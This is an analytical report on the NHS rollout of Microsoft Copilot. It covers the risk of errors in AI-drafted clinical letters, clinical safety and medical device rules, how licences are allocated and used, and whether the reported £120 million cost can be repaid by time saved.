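Nobody has broken the rule. The cardiologist made the clinical decision and the secretary did the administration. The mistakes are harmless while the letter is a draft, but they start to affect care when someone acts on it or fails to act because of it. The GP practice leaves the repeat prescription at 5 mg, and the patient stays dizzy and may fall. The missing allergy might do no harm for a year, until another doctor checks her GP record, finds no allergy and prescribes penicillin for a chest infection.

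NHS England expects the user, in this case the secretary, to catch such errors. The February policy makes users accountable for verifying what Copilot produces, and the guidance advises them to check facts against an independent second source where possible. The secretary can compare the letter with the notes, but lacks the clinical training to notice that 5 mg looks odd for a patient with dizziness. The cardiologist would probably spot it. Many trusts presumably require the clinician to approve letters, but the national policy does not.

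After that, the letter goes to people who have no formal duty to check it. The patient may notice the wrong dose, because the cardiologist told her to halve it. The GP is less likely to notice, since 5 mg matches the existing prescription.

An allergy missing from a letter is harder to catch than a wrong dose. A careful reader may question the dose, but has to check the letter against the notes to find the omission. The pilot guide *Responsible use of M365 Copilot for NHS.net Connect* warned that "important context may be lost" if staff rely on Copilot alone to summarise.

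The policy also requires staff to label everything Copilot generates and to tell recipients that it needs human review because it may be "inaccurate, unreliable or offensive". That warning would be out of place on a letter to a heart patient, and a GP might take it to mean that nobody had checked the dose. The policy does not specify whether staff may remove the label after checking. A line naming the clinician who approved the letter would be more useful.

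### How well people catch the mistakes

Secretaries who type from dictation also get doses wrong, so it would be unfair to compare Copilot's letters with a perfect one. Copilot summarised reports accurately in a small test by the Department for Business and Trade, which is a reason not to assume that AI drafts are worse than typed ones, though the reports were not clinical documents.

Relying on review is quite reasonable for a single letter. The letter is short, the secretary has the notes open, and the cardiologist remembers the patient. A competent person who compares the two documents line by line should find both mistakes.

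A 2025 case involving another product shows how this can fail. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, by rationals, reports that a healthy man in his twenties in London was invited to diabetic eye screening after Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health, summarised a hospital visit for his GP record. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, but the summary recorded chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, listed medicines and doses, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

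A human reviewer at the GP practice noticed problems in the draft, but got distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version. A nurse found the error the day after the invitation arrived, when the man came in for a routine blood test. An NHS representative called it a one-off case of human error. That is partly fair, but if a person has to correct every draft, some errors will get through when that person is tired or busy.

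Healthwatch England, which represents patients, began studying ambient voice tools, or AI scribes, after people told its local branches that the tools were causing errors in medical records. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch found both kinds of mistake. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026 and a request for people's own experiences. These are good ways to learn what patients think and what kinds of error they notice, but they can't measure how many notes contain errors.

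These results apply only partly to Copilot. A scribe can mistranscribe the name of a drug. Copilot can't make that mistake when it works from typed notes, though a Teams transcript can contain it. Both tools can add false information or leave out facts.

Even a low error rate could matter at the scale of the NHS. Suppose one draft in 100 contains a serious mistake and reviewers catch nine out of ten of these. If a secretary drafts 30 letters a day, one serious mistake would get through about every 33 working days. Few people would notice a problem at that rate, but across 10,000 secretaries, 300 mistakes would get through each day. These rates are invented, and the real ones may be much better or worse.

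Reviewers may also become less careful over time. Someone who has found nothing wrong in the last 80 drafts is likely to read the next one faster, particularly if their manager expects Copilot to save them 43 minutes a day. People tend to trust computer output too readily, which is known as automation bias. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to trusts from NHS England and the medicines regulator, lists automation bias among the risks to consider when using scribes. The letter does not cover Copilot, but a secretary reading a fluent draft is in much the same position as a doctor reading a scribe's notes.

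### The safety standards and Copilot's safety case

The NHS has two standards for managing risks to patients from health IT. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. NHS England's *Digital clinical safety assurance* explains that the manufacturer assesses the product's risks and gives its findings to the trust, which then assesses the risks of how it will use the product with its own staff and systems. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer who is a senior clinician with a current professional registration and training in clinical risk.

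Their work produces two main documents. The hazard log lists each thing that could go wrong, the harm it could do to a patient, the measures against it and the final assessment of the risk. For the cardiologist's letter, an entry might look like this:

- **Hazard:** a draft letter gives the wrong dose of a medicine.
- **Possible harm:** the patient takes too much or too little.
- **Measure:** a clinician compares all medicines and allergies with the notes before the letter goes out.
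- **Remaining risk:** low if clinicians do this every time, higher if they do not.

The clinical safety case is the argument, based on the log and other evidence, that the system is safe enough to release. If that argument relies on clinicians checking the medicines, the safety case should include some evidence that they do.

NHS England says in its guidance that a clinical safety case and hazard log are "available" for Copilot, but no public copy has been found. Flashman, chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, had heard that NHS England produced a DCB0129 document after the pilot, and asked, "where is that?" NHSmail's *Clinical Safety* support page, updated in April 2024, several months before the Copilot pilot, points only to a safety case for the shared Office 365 service.

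"Available" may mean available to trusts. Any health organisation considering a product can ask for the manufacturer's DCB0129 documents and should receive them, so clinical safety officers may well have read Copilot's. Patients and outside researchers cannot see whether the log covers a wrong dose in a letter, or whether NHS England updated the log when it began to allow clinical administration in February 2026.

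The published documents do not fill this gap. None of the five risks in Davenport's DPIA is about a patient getting the wrong treatment. That is normal for a data protection document, so the safety case should cover that risk.

Each trust should also do its own DCB0160 assessment. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells organisations to check that the developer complies with DCB0129, and not to adopt a technology that fails to meet the standards. The local assessment matters a lot for Copilot because trusts can use it so differently. A trust that gives its licences to the finance department has little to assess, but another might have 300 secretaries drafting letters from clinic notes, which would need much more scrutiny.

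The standards also have weaknesses. NHS England describes compliance as mandatory on one page, but its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that organisations need only "have regard to" the current versions. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply, which NHS England is likely to use when it revises the standards. The current versions date from 2018, and NHS England accepts that they do not adequately address AI. In 2025 it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers, who consistently found the checks on compliance insufficient. According to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a public consultation on the standards ran until 11 September 2026.

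The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which examined electronic prescribing systems in May 2026, also found inadequate national oversight of compliance with the safety standards, according to *AI scribes in the NHS*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. If nobody reliably checks prescribing software, probably nobody checks every trust's assessment of an office assistant. The same body is now investigating AI scribes and expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

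### Why Copilot is probably not a medical device

UK law treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for medical purposes, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising establish that intention. Software that counts as a device has to meet the medical device regulations. For other software, a trust has to rely mainly on NHS standards and its own checks.

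The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explained how this works for scribes in MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Its guidance does not cover Copilot directly, but several of the examples are close:

- A tool that drafts a discharge summary or letter from the patient's record, for a clinician to review, is not a device.
- Software that summarises a meeting between clinical experts does not have a medical purpose just because the summary is useful for clinical decisions.
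- A tool that adds suggested diagnoses to its summary is a device, even if it displays a warning that the suggestions do not replace normal diagnosis.
- A tool that only writes summaries is also a device if its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

By analogy, Copilot is not a device when it drafts the cardiologist's letter or summarises a team meeting about patients. A doctor who asks it for a diagnosis breaks NHS policy, but the MHRA does not treat misuse alone as creating a new intended purpose. Microsoft could change Copilot's status by advertising it as a way to choose treatments. In Microsoft's June announcement, Darren Hardman expected AI to "support better decision-making across the health service". That is probably too vague to count as a medical claim, and he may have meant decisions by managers.

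The main argument for judging software by its intended purpose is that almost any general tool can contribute to a clinical decision. If usefulness to doctors made software a medical device, Word and Outlook might need certificates. Doctors also consult digital copies of medical texts, but the MHRA does not regard software that only reproduces such a text as a device.

The Royal College of Physicians objected to the result in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, arguing that similar products could face different rules because of how companies market them. It also argues that summarising is never purely clerical, because the software selects what is important enough to include. The missing allergy supports this, since leaving it out had the same effect as judging it unimportant, even though nobody asked Copilot for a clinical judgement.

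The college expects more of the responsibility for errors to fall on individual clinicians and trusts. The BMJ's *AI scribes* reports a related complaint that doctors now have to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. For Copilot, the policy makes whoever typed the prompt responsible for judging accuracy, and that person may not be a clinician.

Few AI scribes had medical device status even before the MHRA published its guidance. The preprint *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reports that a November 2025 search found 118 AI scribe products on offer to UK clinicians. Only nine explicitly claimed to be Class I devices, the lowest-risk class.

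### Use beyond the intended purpose

A scribe's manufacturer can reduce misuse by building a product that does only one job. Microsoft cannot easily do this with Copilot, because people buy it to help with almost anything they write. NHS England has narrowed Copilot's purpose in a policy, but doctors can still type a question about antibiotics into the same box they use to draft emails, and some probably will on a night shift with no senior colleague nearby.

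NHS England acknowledges this risk in its guidance. It warns that people can use a language model in ways that go "beyond its intended use", and that the model can unintentionally introduce new functions. It tells organisations to monitor use continuously.

The MHRA prefers manufacturers to deal with foreseeable misuse through product design. It calls warnings "the lowest level of risk reduction". The known safeguards against clinical misuse of Copilot are mostly of this kind: a policy, some training and a message that the answer may be wrong. Keeping Copilot out of patient record systems is a stronger measure, but a doctor who wants to use it to assess a patient can copy the details into it in a few seconds.

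Monitoring is also difficult because the process for retrieving prompts suits investigations better than routine checks. For the regular audits that NHS England recommends, a trust could have a clinician check 50 Copilot-drafted letters a month against the notes, first as Copilot drafted them and then as staff sent them. The first check would show how often Copilot makes mistakes, and the second how many of those mistakes staff miss.

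## How licences reach staff and how much they are used

NHS England allocates Copilot licences to trusts, each trust chooses which staff will get one, and an administrator assigns them. Whether staff keep using Copilot then depends on whether they find it useful. There is a fair amount of public information about how trusts get licences, but very little about how much staff use them. As of early December 2026, NHS England does not appear to have published a national count of licences assigned or of people using them.

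### How many licences a trust gets

NHS England allocates licences by headcount, typically "starting at" around 2,000 per trust. It has not published the formula, and "starting at" could mean that 2,000 is the usual minimum or the usual first batch.

Whether NHS England sets a minimum per trust or gives every trust the same proportion matters most to large trusts. England has roughly 200 trusts, so 505,000 licences come to an average of about 2,500 each. If every trust gets at least 2,000 and the remaining 105,000 or so are shared out by headcount, a trust with 20,000 staff would get about 3,400 licences, or one for every six people. A trust with 4,000 staff would get about 2,300, enough for more than half of its workforce. If every trust eventually gets the same proportion instead, the larger trust would get about 6,600 and the smaller one about 1,300.

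### What changed in June 2026

Before the agreement, organisations on NHS.net Connect bought their own licences unless they were in the pilot. *Onboarding to M365 Copilot*, an NHS support page last reviewed in October 2025, gives the procedure:

1. The organisation meets the technical requirements, writes its own data protection impact assessment and joins the national scheme for sensitivity labels.
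2. It buys licences from Microsoft or its usual reseller.
3. A local administrator asks the help desk to load the licences into the NHS.net Connect portal, where administrators manage accounts.
4. The administrator assigns the licences to individual users.

The central allocation removes the need to buy licences. It may also remove the need for a help desk request, if NHS England now loads the licences itself, but the other steps probably still apply. As recently as April 2026, the *Microsoft 365 Licence Matrix* listed Copilot among the extras that organisations had to buy.

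Some trusts had bought Copilot licences shortly before NHS England announced an allocation for every trust. In March, less than three months before that announcement, Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust (2026) announced a three-year agreement that would give it "an additional 6,500" licences each year. This probably means the same 6,500 licences throughout, rather than 6,500 new ones every year, because the trust expected them to cover all its corporate staff and about 1,600 frontline colleagues.

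It is unclear whether Manchester's allocation adds to the licences it bought or replaces them. When NHS England began providing some other Microsoft licences centrally, they replaced those organisations had bought. According to the *Onboarding Guide for Local Administrators*, each organisation then had to ask its reseller to reduce its contract, and the result depended on the contract's terms. An early buyer of Copilot could therefore end up with more licences than it planned for, or a contract it no longer needs.

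### Who can have one

Each trust decides who gets its licences. Manchester plans to give about three quarters of its 6,500 licences to corporate staff, which fits the evidence that people who handle a lot of email and documents save the most time.

Birmingham Community Healthcare chose a narrower test. HTN reports that its 1,000 licences are for trying out AI in high-volume administration and "decision support systems". The administrative use is sensible, but in hospitals "decision support" often means software that helps clinicians choose tests or treatments, and NHS England does not allow Copilot to be used for that. The trust may have meant support for managers' decisions.

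Technical requirements narrow the choice further. According to the *M365 Copilot Technical Readiness Guide*, each user needs:

- a base Microsoft 365 licence of the type called E3
- a licence for the desktop versions of Word, Excel and the other office programs
- multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone (with some exceptions)
- a work device that the organisation manages securely

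Copilot requires a desktop licence assigned to a person rather than a computer. This could be a problem on wards, where staff log in to whichever machine is free. A trust that has licensed its ward computers by device would need separate personal licences before it could give ward staff Copilot.

It is also unclear who pays for the desktop licence. One part of the guide treats it as included in the national service, while another tells organisations to supply it themselves. The April licence list supports the second account, because the national E3 licence it describes excludes the desktop programs.

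### Accepting the rules and learning the tool

Organisations must make sure that users understand and accept the acceptable use policy. NHS England gives them a template message to send, but nothing in the published onboarding steps stops someone who ignores it from getting a licence. A trust can add its own check, as Sherwood Forest Hospitals did in the pilot by requiring a promise from staff before they got a licence.

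The published prerequisites do not include training either. *Onboarding to M365 Copilot* directs people with questions about features or prompts to self-led courses on Viva Learning, Microsoft's training platform. It also offers organisations an "adoption pathway", a guide based on the pilot that helps them check their readiness, plan and involve the right people. The page calls this guide essential, but a trust can obtain and assign licences without using it.

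The June agreement came with a promise of more help, quoted by TechRadar as an "extensive training and adoption program". The training will need to be extensive, because a trust with 2,000 licences would have to run 100 sessions to give everyone an hour's teaching in groups of 20, and then repeat some for people who were on shift.

Colleagues may have to do much of the teaching. TechRadar describes a similar rollout in Wales, where the councils of Rhondda Cynon Taf, Swansea and Carmarthenshire used their own practitioners to teach others. This seems a good model for a hospital, because a ward clerk who already uses Copilot for the rota can show another clerk how to do it. It also fits what happened at the Department for Business and Trade, where formal courses made little difference.

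Microsoft also runs a scheme that pays approved outside firms to promote the deployment and use of its products, including Copilot, in up to 120 NHS organisations. The firms must provide evidence of their work. They have much more reason to increase the number of users than to tell a trust that one of its teams doesn't need Copilot.

### Trusts with their own tenant and general practices

NHS England promised an allocation to "each NHS trust", so trusts that run their own tenant should receive one too. The published onboarding steps do not fit these trusts, because the portal and the national labels belong to NHS.net Connect. They have to configure Copilot themselves, including its labels and web search. This is more work, but if a member of staff makes a Teams site public by mistake, it is open only to that trust rather than to the whole national service. Microsoft's partner scheme is only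 for organisations with at least 150 users on the shared tenant, so many of these trusts probably cannot use it.

In June, NHS England did not mention a licence allocation for general practices. But practices on NHS.net Connect have Copilot Chat, which the *How to Guide for Copilot Extensibility Management* describes as enabled for all users on the shared tenant.

NHS.net Connect places each organisation on its Standard or Enhanced Service, according to what its users need, and allows the paid Copilot assistant only on the Enhanced Service. A practice on the Standard Service therefore cannot buy Copilot to add to its basic licences.

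Microsoft has since relaxed its own rule so that, from 1 December 2026, companies can buy Copilot without a qualifying Microsoft 365 subscription, according to Observer's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Offers Companies $7,500 in Credits* (2026). If this also applies to the NHS, the remaining obstacle for these practices would be NHS.net Connect's policy.

### How far the rollout had got by late 2026

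NHS England expected to complete the rollout by October, and Microsoft's target is 200,000 users by early December. Neither appears to have announced whether it met its target. The latest public total is West's figure of 70,000 users from October 2025, before the agreement.

A few trusts have published something:

- Manchester had issued about 1,500 licences by March 2026, before its larger purchase.
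- Birmingham Community Healthcare was rolling out its 1,000 over the summer.
- University Hospital Southampton had set aside capital funding to support Copilot by August, according to HTN (2026), but was still writing guidance for staff on which uses of AI it would permit.

None of the three appears to have published how many people use Copilot, or how often. Three are too few to show whether the rollout is on time. Southampton's case suggests that some trusts may receive licences before they have finished writing their own rules.

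NHS England could probably count assigned licences easily, because administrators assign them through the NHS.net Connect portal and only trusts with their own tenant would need to report their numbers. Usage data, which the Department for Business and Trade published for its own trial, would be more informative.

Local evaluations may follow. Birmingham Community Healthcare plans to judge its digital programme, of which Copilot is a small part, by measurable improvements, feedback and case studies. It expects productivity to rise by about 2% a year, or nine minutes of a 7.5-hour day. Case studies can explain how a team uses a tool, but if the trust collects only successful ones, it will repeat the problem that Office Watch described in the national pilot.

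### A patient safety manager's first login

A senior patient safety manager got access to Copilot before receiving any useful advice about it, according to an anonymous account published by the charity Patient Safety Learning. The manager received an email announcing that Copilot had launched and was free for all NHS staff. After logging in, the manager saw shared documents, HR folders, meeting notes and files containing sensitive patient information, as well as "duty of candour" letters, in which a trust tells patients or families that something went wrong with their care. Worried that this material might now be on the internet, the manager closed Copilot and wrote to the trust's information governance team.

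The team replied by citing its blanket ban on entering patient and staff data, and said anyone who entered it would be responsible. The manager wanted clear rules on what to enter, examples of safe tasks, an explanation of where the data is kept and demonstrations for particular jobs.

The account is undated, but it probably describes Copilot Chat rather than the paid assistant, because the launch was free and open to all staff. Copilot Chat does not search a user's files by itself, so the manager was probably looking at a list of their own files in the same app. Flashman, the charity's chief digital officer, reassured the manager that the documents would stay in Microsoft's cloud and that Copilot should not change who could view them. A short explanation in the launch email might have prevented the panic.

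Flashman then asked frontline staff at other organisations about their rollouts, and judged every one they described to be "sub-optimal". His LinkedIn post on the subject had just over 40,000 views, and NHS England's lead for the Copilot rollout joined the discussion. His findings are weaker evidence than a survey would be, because he does not say how many organisations he asked, and people with a bad experience are more likely to reply to a post like his. But the manager's questions were basic, and it is worrying that the trust could not answer them.

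He concluded that leaving implementation largely to local organisations was a mistake, but he still thought they should hold the webinars and training sessions, using materials NHS England had developed from the pilot. Some national guidance existed, but he suspected many frontline staff had never seen it.

### The case for local control

A trust knows which secretaries have a backlog of letters and which old Teams sites nobody has tidied, and it is legally responsible for the data it keeps in Microsoft 365. NHS England expects the amount of patient information Copilot uses to depend on how each organisation uses its office programs. A single set of instructions might therefore be too strict for a finance team and too loose for a sexual health clinic.

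Local staff are also likely to find uses that a national team would miss. Microsoft describes adoption among the early NHS users as coming from wards and offices rather than from boards. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this account, but it is plausible, since people who do a repetitive job usually know best which part of it to automate.

The weakness of local control is that staff doing the same job can get very different advice. The manager's trust told staff to keep all patient and staff data out of Copilot. An AI policy from Rotherham, Doncaster and South Humber NHS Foundation Trust, quoted in HTN's *National roll out of Microsoft Copilot announced for 500,000 NHS staff*, encourages staff to "explore new ideas, challenge conventional practices". A patient safety manager does much the same work in Doncaster as in Devon, so there is little reason for the rules on entering a patient's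 name to differ. Flashman's criticism seems right about those rules, but choosing who gets a licence and correcting old permissions must stay local.

### Accenture's rollout

The consultancy Accenture is the best-known example of high adoption. According to Microsoft's *Accenture is rolling out Copilot to a workforce the size of Denver*, 89% of one group of roughly 200,000 licence holders used Copilot in a given month. In a survey of the same group, 84% said they would "deeply miss" it.

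Accenture began its Copilot rollout in August 2023 with a few hundred senior leaders and selected employees, then expanded it to 20,000 people and studied how they used it before going further. It gave leaders one-to-one training, ran group sessions and set up an online community for employees to help each other. Roughly three years after it started, Accenture is extending Copilot to about 743,000 people. Microsoft's plan for the NHS allows 12 months to roll it out to 505,000 staff.

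The NHS also has a harder job because most of Accenture's employees presumably work on their own laptops, while many nurses share a computer and use it mainly for patient records. A trust might get close to 89% in its finance department but fall far short of that on a surgical ward. The Next Web called it an open question whether NHS England could repeat Accenture's approach across a workforce with such varied digital skills.

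Microsoft published Accenture's figures, and the two companies have a joint venture, Avanade, so neither is a neutral source. It is also very hard to believe that routine tasks became 15 times faster, as 97% of employees reported. At that rate, a two-hour task would take eight minutes, yet only 53% reported significant improvements in productivity and efficiency. The 89% usage figure is more credible because software can count users automatically.

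### How many businesses pay for Copilot

Most of Microsoft's business subscribers still do not pay for Copilot, but the share who do is growing quickly. In January 2026 Microsoft had 15 million paid seats among 450 million business subscribers, or about 3% (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). By July it had 30 million, or about 7%, Foley reported after that month's results. The 3% figure in The Next Web's June article about the NHS agreement was therefore already out of date.

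Use has grown too. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* reported in October that the number of daily users had risen more than fivefold in a year. Without the starting number, we cannot work out what proportion of licence holders use Copilot every day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in July that "usage intensity" had reached the level of Outlook or Teams. That would be a large increase from 2024, when licence holders at the Department for Business and Trade averaged about one Copilot action a day.

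The paying share is a weak guide to whether NHS staff will use their licences, because it measures how many licences employers have bought, often at a discount, and some of those may be unused. NHS England's agreement covers about a third of trust staff, far above 7%, but that coverage results from one central purchase.

The Next Web reports that people who stopped using Copilot most often cited distrust of its answers as the reason. Longer training would not necessarily persuade them to return, particularly if their distrust was justified.

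### Monthly use and time saved

Tony Leraris, Accenture's chief information officer, argues that high use is evidence of value because people wouldn't be using Copilot if it weren't useful. Steady daily use would be a good sign, since few people return every day to a tool that wastes their time.

Monthly use is a much lower threshold, because a "monthly active user" is normally anyone who has used the product at least once in the month. A nurse who asks Copilot to shorten one email counts the same as a secretary who drafts 30 letters a day with it.

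A trust's adoption rate does not measure how much time Copilot saves. Suppose a trust has 2,000 licence holders and 89% of them, or 1,780 people, use Copilot in a month. The trust would report 89% adoption whether each of them used it once and saved ten minutes, for a total of about 300 hours, or saved 43 minutes on each of 21 working days, for a total of nearly 27,000 hours.

The number of users can also rise without anyone getting faster, for example if a manager sends reminders to people with unused licences.

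Researchers can use surveys to ask staff directly about time, but surveys miss people who do not respond. In the UK tax authority's trial, only 45% of the staff randomly assigned a licence answered the survey, according to Observer.

Microsoft is now testing a feature of Agent 365 that estimates how long a task normally takes a person and how much of the work Copilot did. Agent 365 is part of the NHS agreement, but it is unclear whether trusts will get this feature. The feature may help them find the tasks where Copilot does the most work, but its estimates depend on the time assumed for each task, and a discharge letter that takes ten minutes for one patient may take an hour for another.

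A trust that hands out its licences in stages could get better evidence with little extra effort. It could give Copilot to a randomly chosen half of its medical secretaries in January and to the rest in April. Before April, it could compare how many letters each group finished and how long patients waited for them.

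## What the agreement costs and what would repay it

NHS England and Microsoft have not published the price of the Copilot agreement. Press reports put it at about £120 million, but it is unclear whether that covers one year or the whole term. If it covers one year, each licence costs about £238 a year, and a member of staff would repay that by saving less than three minutes per working day. That calculation counts staff time as money, but a trust gets the money only if it then spends less on staff.

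### The reported £120 million

The day after the announcement, CXM's *Half a Million NHS Staff Are Getting Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported that NHS England had not disclosed the cost. No public contract notice or parliamentary answer appears to give a figure either.

The Next Web wrote that the £120 million covers Copilot, Copilot Studio and the software for governing agents, but gave no source and did not say what period the sum covers. Miami Herald's *Microsoft and Copilot just hit a jackpot in healthcare* converted the sum to "$152 million annually" and credited BBC News. This is the only direct sign that the figure is yearly, and it is second-hand. The article also says Microsoft planned to onboard everyone by October, which Microsoft did not say.

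The list price is some evidence that the £120 million covers one year. The Next Web puts the price at $30 per user per month, which for 505,000 people is about $182 million a year, or £144 million at the Miami Herald's exchange rate. NHS England therefore got a discount of about 16% if the £120 million covers one year, or 72% if it covers three. The smaller discount seems more likely, but Microsoft had good reason to offer a low price to such a prominent customer.

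The calculations below assume that £120 million pays for all 505,000 licences for one year. At that price, three years would cost £360 million, or 3.6% of the £10 billion NHS England has for technology, digital and data over the same period.

### How much time repays a licence

Suppose an hour of staff time costs £25, including pension and other employer costs. Someone who works 220 days of 7.5 hours then costs £41,250 a year, which is probably about right for an experienced secretary and far too low for a consultant. At that rate, a £238 licence covers its cost if it saves 9.5 hours a year, or 2.6 minutes per working day. If the £120 million covers three years, saving less than one minute a day is enough.

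Training, staffing and technical support add to the cost of the licence. Two hours of training would add £50 per person. If a trust with 2,500 licences employs two people at £50,000 each to run Copilot and help its users, that adds £40 per licence. NHS England also has a separate £14.5 million Microsoft support contract from May 2025 to April 2028, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of public contracts. The contract isn't specific to Copilot, but charging all of it to Copilot would add only about £10 per licence per year. Together with the licence, these costs come to about £337.

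When licences go unused, each person who does use Copilot has to save more time to cover the agreement's cost. The table divides the full cost among those users, and its last column adds five minutes a day for checking drafts.

| Share of licences in use | Minutes to repay the licence | With training and support | With checking as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.6 | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| 89% (Accenture's monthly figure) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
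| 50% | 5.2 | 7.4 | 12.4 |
| 25% | 10.4 | 14.7 | 19.7 |

Office staff should manage this fairly easily. In the experiment at 66 firms, access to Copilot cut time spent on email by about 17 minutes a day. That average includes people who had access but didn't use it, so it should be compared with the first row of the table. For a nurse, saving less than three minutes a day on email would roughly cover the cost of the licence but not the training and support.

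Agents could add to the bill. Before June, trusts had to buy credits to run them, and it is unclear whether the agreement includes any. A help desk agent that answers thousands of questions a month could cost much more than one that is rarely used.

### Why saved time is not saved money

Suppose 100 medical secretaries at a trust each save 12 minutes a day. Together they save 20 hours a day, which is the work of two or three full-time people. But the trust still pays all 100 salaries, so its costs rise by the £23,800 a year it now pays for licences.

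To get cash back, the trust has to pay for fewer hours of work. It could leave a post empty when someone retires, cancel overtime or stop hiring agency staff to clear a backlog of letters. One unfilled post would save enough to pay for about 174 licences. To cover the whole £120 million this way, the NHS would need to leave about 2,900 posts unfilled.

That is a small share of the workforce, but the saved minutes may not be where the trust needs them. If a secretary leaves, somebody else has to answer that clinic's phone and deal with patients at the desk. Copilot may have made all 100 secretaries faster at letters without giving any of them a free hour to cover that work.

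Turning saved minutes into patient care is also difficult. A consultant who saves 12 minutes a day saves an hour over a five-day week, enough for three 20-minute appointments. But the hour comes in pieces of two or three minutes between emails, each too short for an appointment. To use the hour, the trust would have to schedule less time for the consultant's paperwork, add appointments to a clinic, and find a room and a nurse. The extra patients may also need tests and treatment, which cost money.

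Staff may use the time they save to finish work at six instead of half past six. That would benefit them, particularly those who do unpaid overtime, and might persuade some to stay in the NHS, but it would not pay for the licence in the meantime.

The Next Web reports an internal NHS England estimate that the saving of 43 minutes a day could free about 3,600 full-time roles for patient care. If all 505,000 people saved that much, the total would equal about 48,000 roles; 3,600 roles works out at only 3.2 minutes per licence holder per day. NHS England may have sensibly assumed that most of the saved time would never reach patients, but it does not appear to have published the calculation. At £41,250 each, 3,600 roles are worth about £149 million a year, not much more than the reported price of the agreement.

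### Could Copilot save hundreds of millions a year?

The government made a much larger claim in October 2025. In *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings*, it said that Copilot could save millions of pounds a month with 100,000 users, and that savings could reach "hundreds of millions of pounds" a year.

This is possible if it refers to the value of staff time. The 400,000 hours a month in the same press release are worth £10 million at £25 an hour, or £120 million a year, which happens to equal the reported price of the June agreement. If 100,000 people each saved 43 minutes a day, that would be worth about £394 million a year. With 505,000 users, even the lower rate of 4 hours each a month would be worth about £606 million a year.

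But the government called these "cost savings" and said the NHS would spend them on patient care. Saving staff time frees up money only if the NHS then spends less on staff. To release £200 million in cash, it would have to do without about 4,800 posts, or the same value in overtime and agency shifts. That is nearly one post for every 20 of the 100,000 users. The government did not say which posts or shifts would go, or mention the price of the licences, which it would have to subtract from the savings.

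The claim therefore seems plausible as an estimate of what the time is worth, but unsupported as a forecast of money saved. A trust that counted its share of the claimed savings in next year's budget would probably overspend.

### The wider Microsoft agreement

Copilot comes on top of a larger deal for ordinary office programs, email, Teams and security software. Digital Health News' *NHS signs new Microsoft deal worth three quarters of a billion pounds* (2023) reported that the deal was worth £774 million over five years, or £155 million a year, and covered 1.5 million staff. NHS England buys the licences through a reseller, Bytes Software Services.

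The official notice on Contracts Finder (2023) gives slightly different details. The term is 34 months, from June 2023 to 31 March 2026, with an option to extend by up to two years. The award is valued at £774.5 million, within a range that starts at £455 million. Both £455 million over 34 months and £774.5 million over 58 months come to about £13.4 million a month, so the award value probably includes both extra years. The yearly cost is about £160 million.

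By that measure, the office software costs roughly £107 per person per year. A Copilot licence, at £238, costs more than twice as much as all that software together, and paying £120 million a year for Copilot would raise the NHS's national Microsoft bill by about three quarters.

It is unclear whether NHS England added Copilot to the 2023 contract or signed a new one. The 2023 notice allows for "alternative technology products", so NHS England could have added Copilot to that contract, which might explain why there seems to be no separate notice. NHS England has presumably extended the contract, since staff still use the software, but no confirmation has been found. With both extra years, the contract would end on 31 March 2028.

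### What central buying achieves

Ministers say buying centrally gets the NHS a better price. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025), Karin Smyth said the agreement saves money by "eliminating redundant local contracts" and by letting the NHS reconfigure its licences. She said it also provides shared security tools, round-the-clock service desks and early access to Copilot.

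The basic argument for a national agreement is sound. A buyer of 505,000 licences can ask for a discount that a trust buying 500 cannot, and one negotiation takes less work than 200. Shared security tools also make it easier to spot an attack on several trusts.

The size of the saving is harder to judge because a saving from a discount depends on the price the NHS would otherwise have paid, and the pricing schedule attached to the 2023 contract notice is redacted. The NHS expected an earlier Microsoft agreement to save "hundreds of millions of pounds", according to NHS England's *Landmark IT deal will provide access to digital tools*. Microsoft put the saving from the 2023 deal at "millions of pounds annually".

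Local NHS bodies still bear some costs under a national deal. Digital Health News understood that each of England's 42 integrated care boards, which plan and pay for local health services, would have to find up to £500,000 extra for the 2023 deal, or up to £21 million in total. The Sussex board also has its own contract with Bytes for Microsoft software, which runs until January 2030 and is worth up to £2.7 million (Contracts Finder, 2026). NHS England has not said whether trusts will have to contribute to the cost of Copilot, now or after the first term.

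### The charge that Microsoft "ripped off" the NHS

At a parliamentary committee hearing on 19 November 2025, Samantha Niblett, the Labour MP for South Derbyshire, said, "I know for a fact how Microsoft have ripped off the NHS", according to Digital Health News' *MPs call for NHS to rely on UK tech firms*. Niblett, who said she had tried to sell to public bodies herself, argued that Microsoft attracts customers with cheap deals, locks them in and then charges far more.

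She does not appear to have published any evidence for the accusation. The figures she gave at the hearing were for the government as a whole: an agreement to spend £9 billion over several years, and £1.9 billion spent on Microsoft licences in its first five months. They show that the government is a very large customer, but not that it pays too much. Her most specific example was that government departments had to pay more after Windows 10 stopped receiving security updates. That fits her account of lock-in better, but it was not about the NHS.

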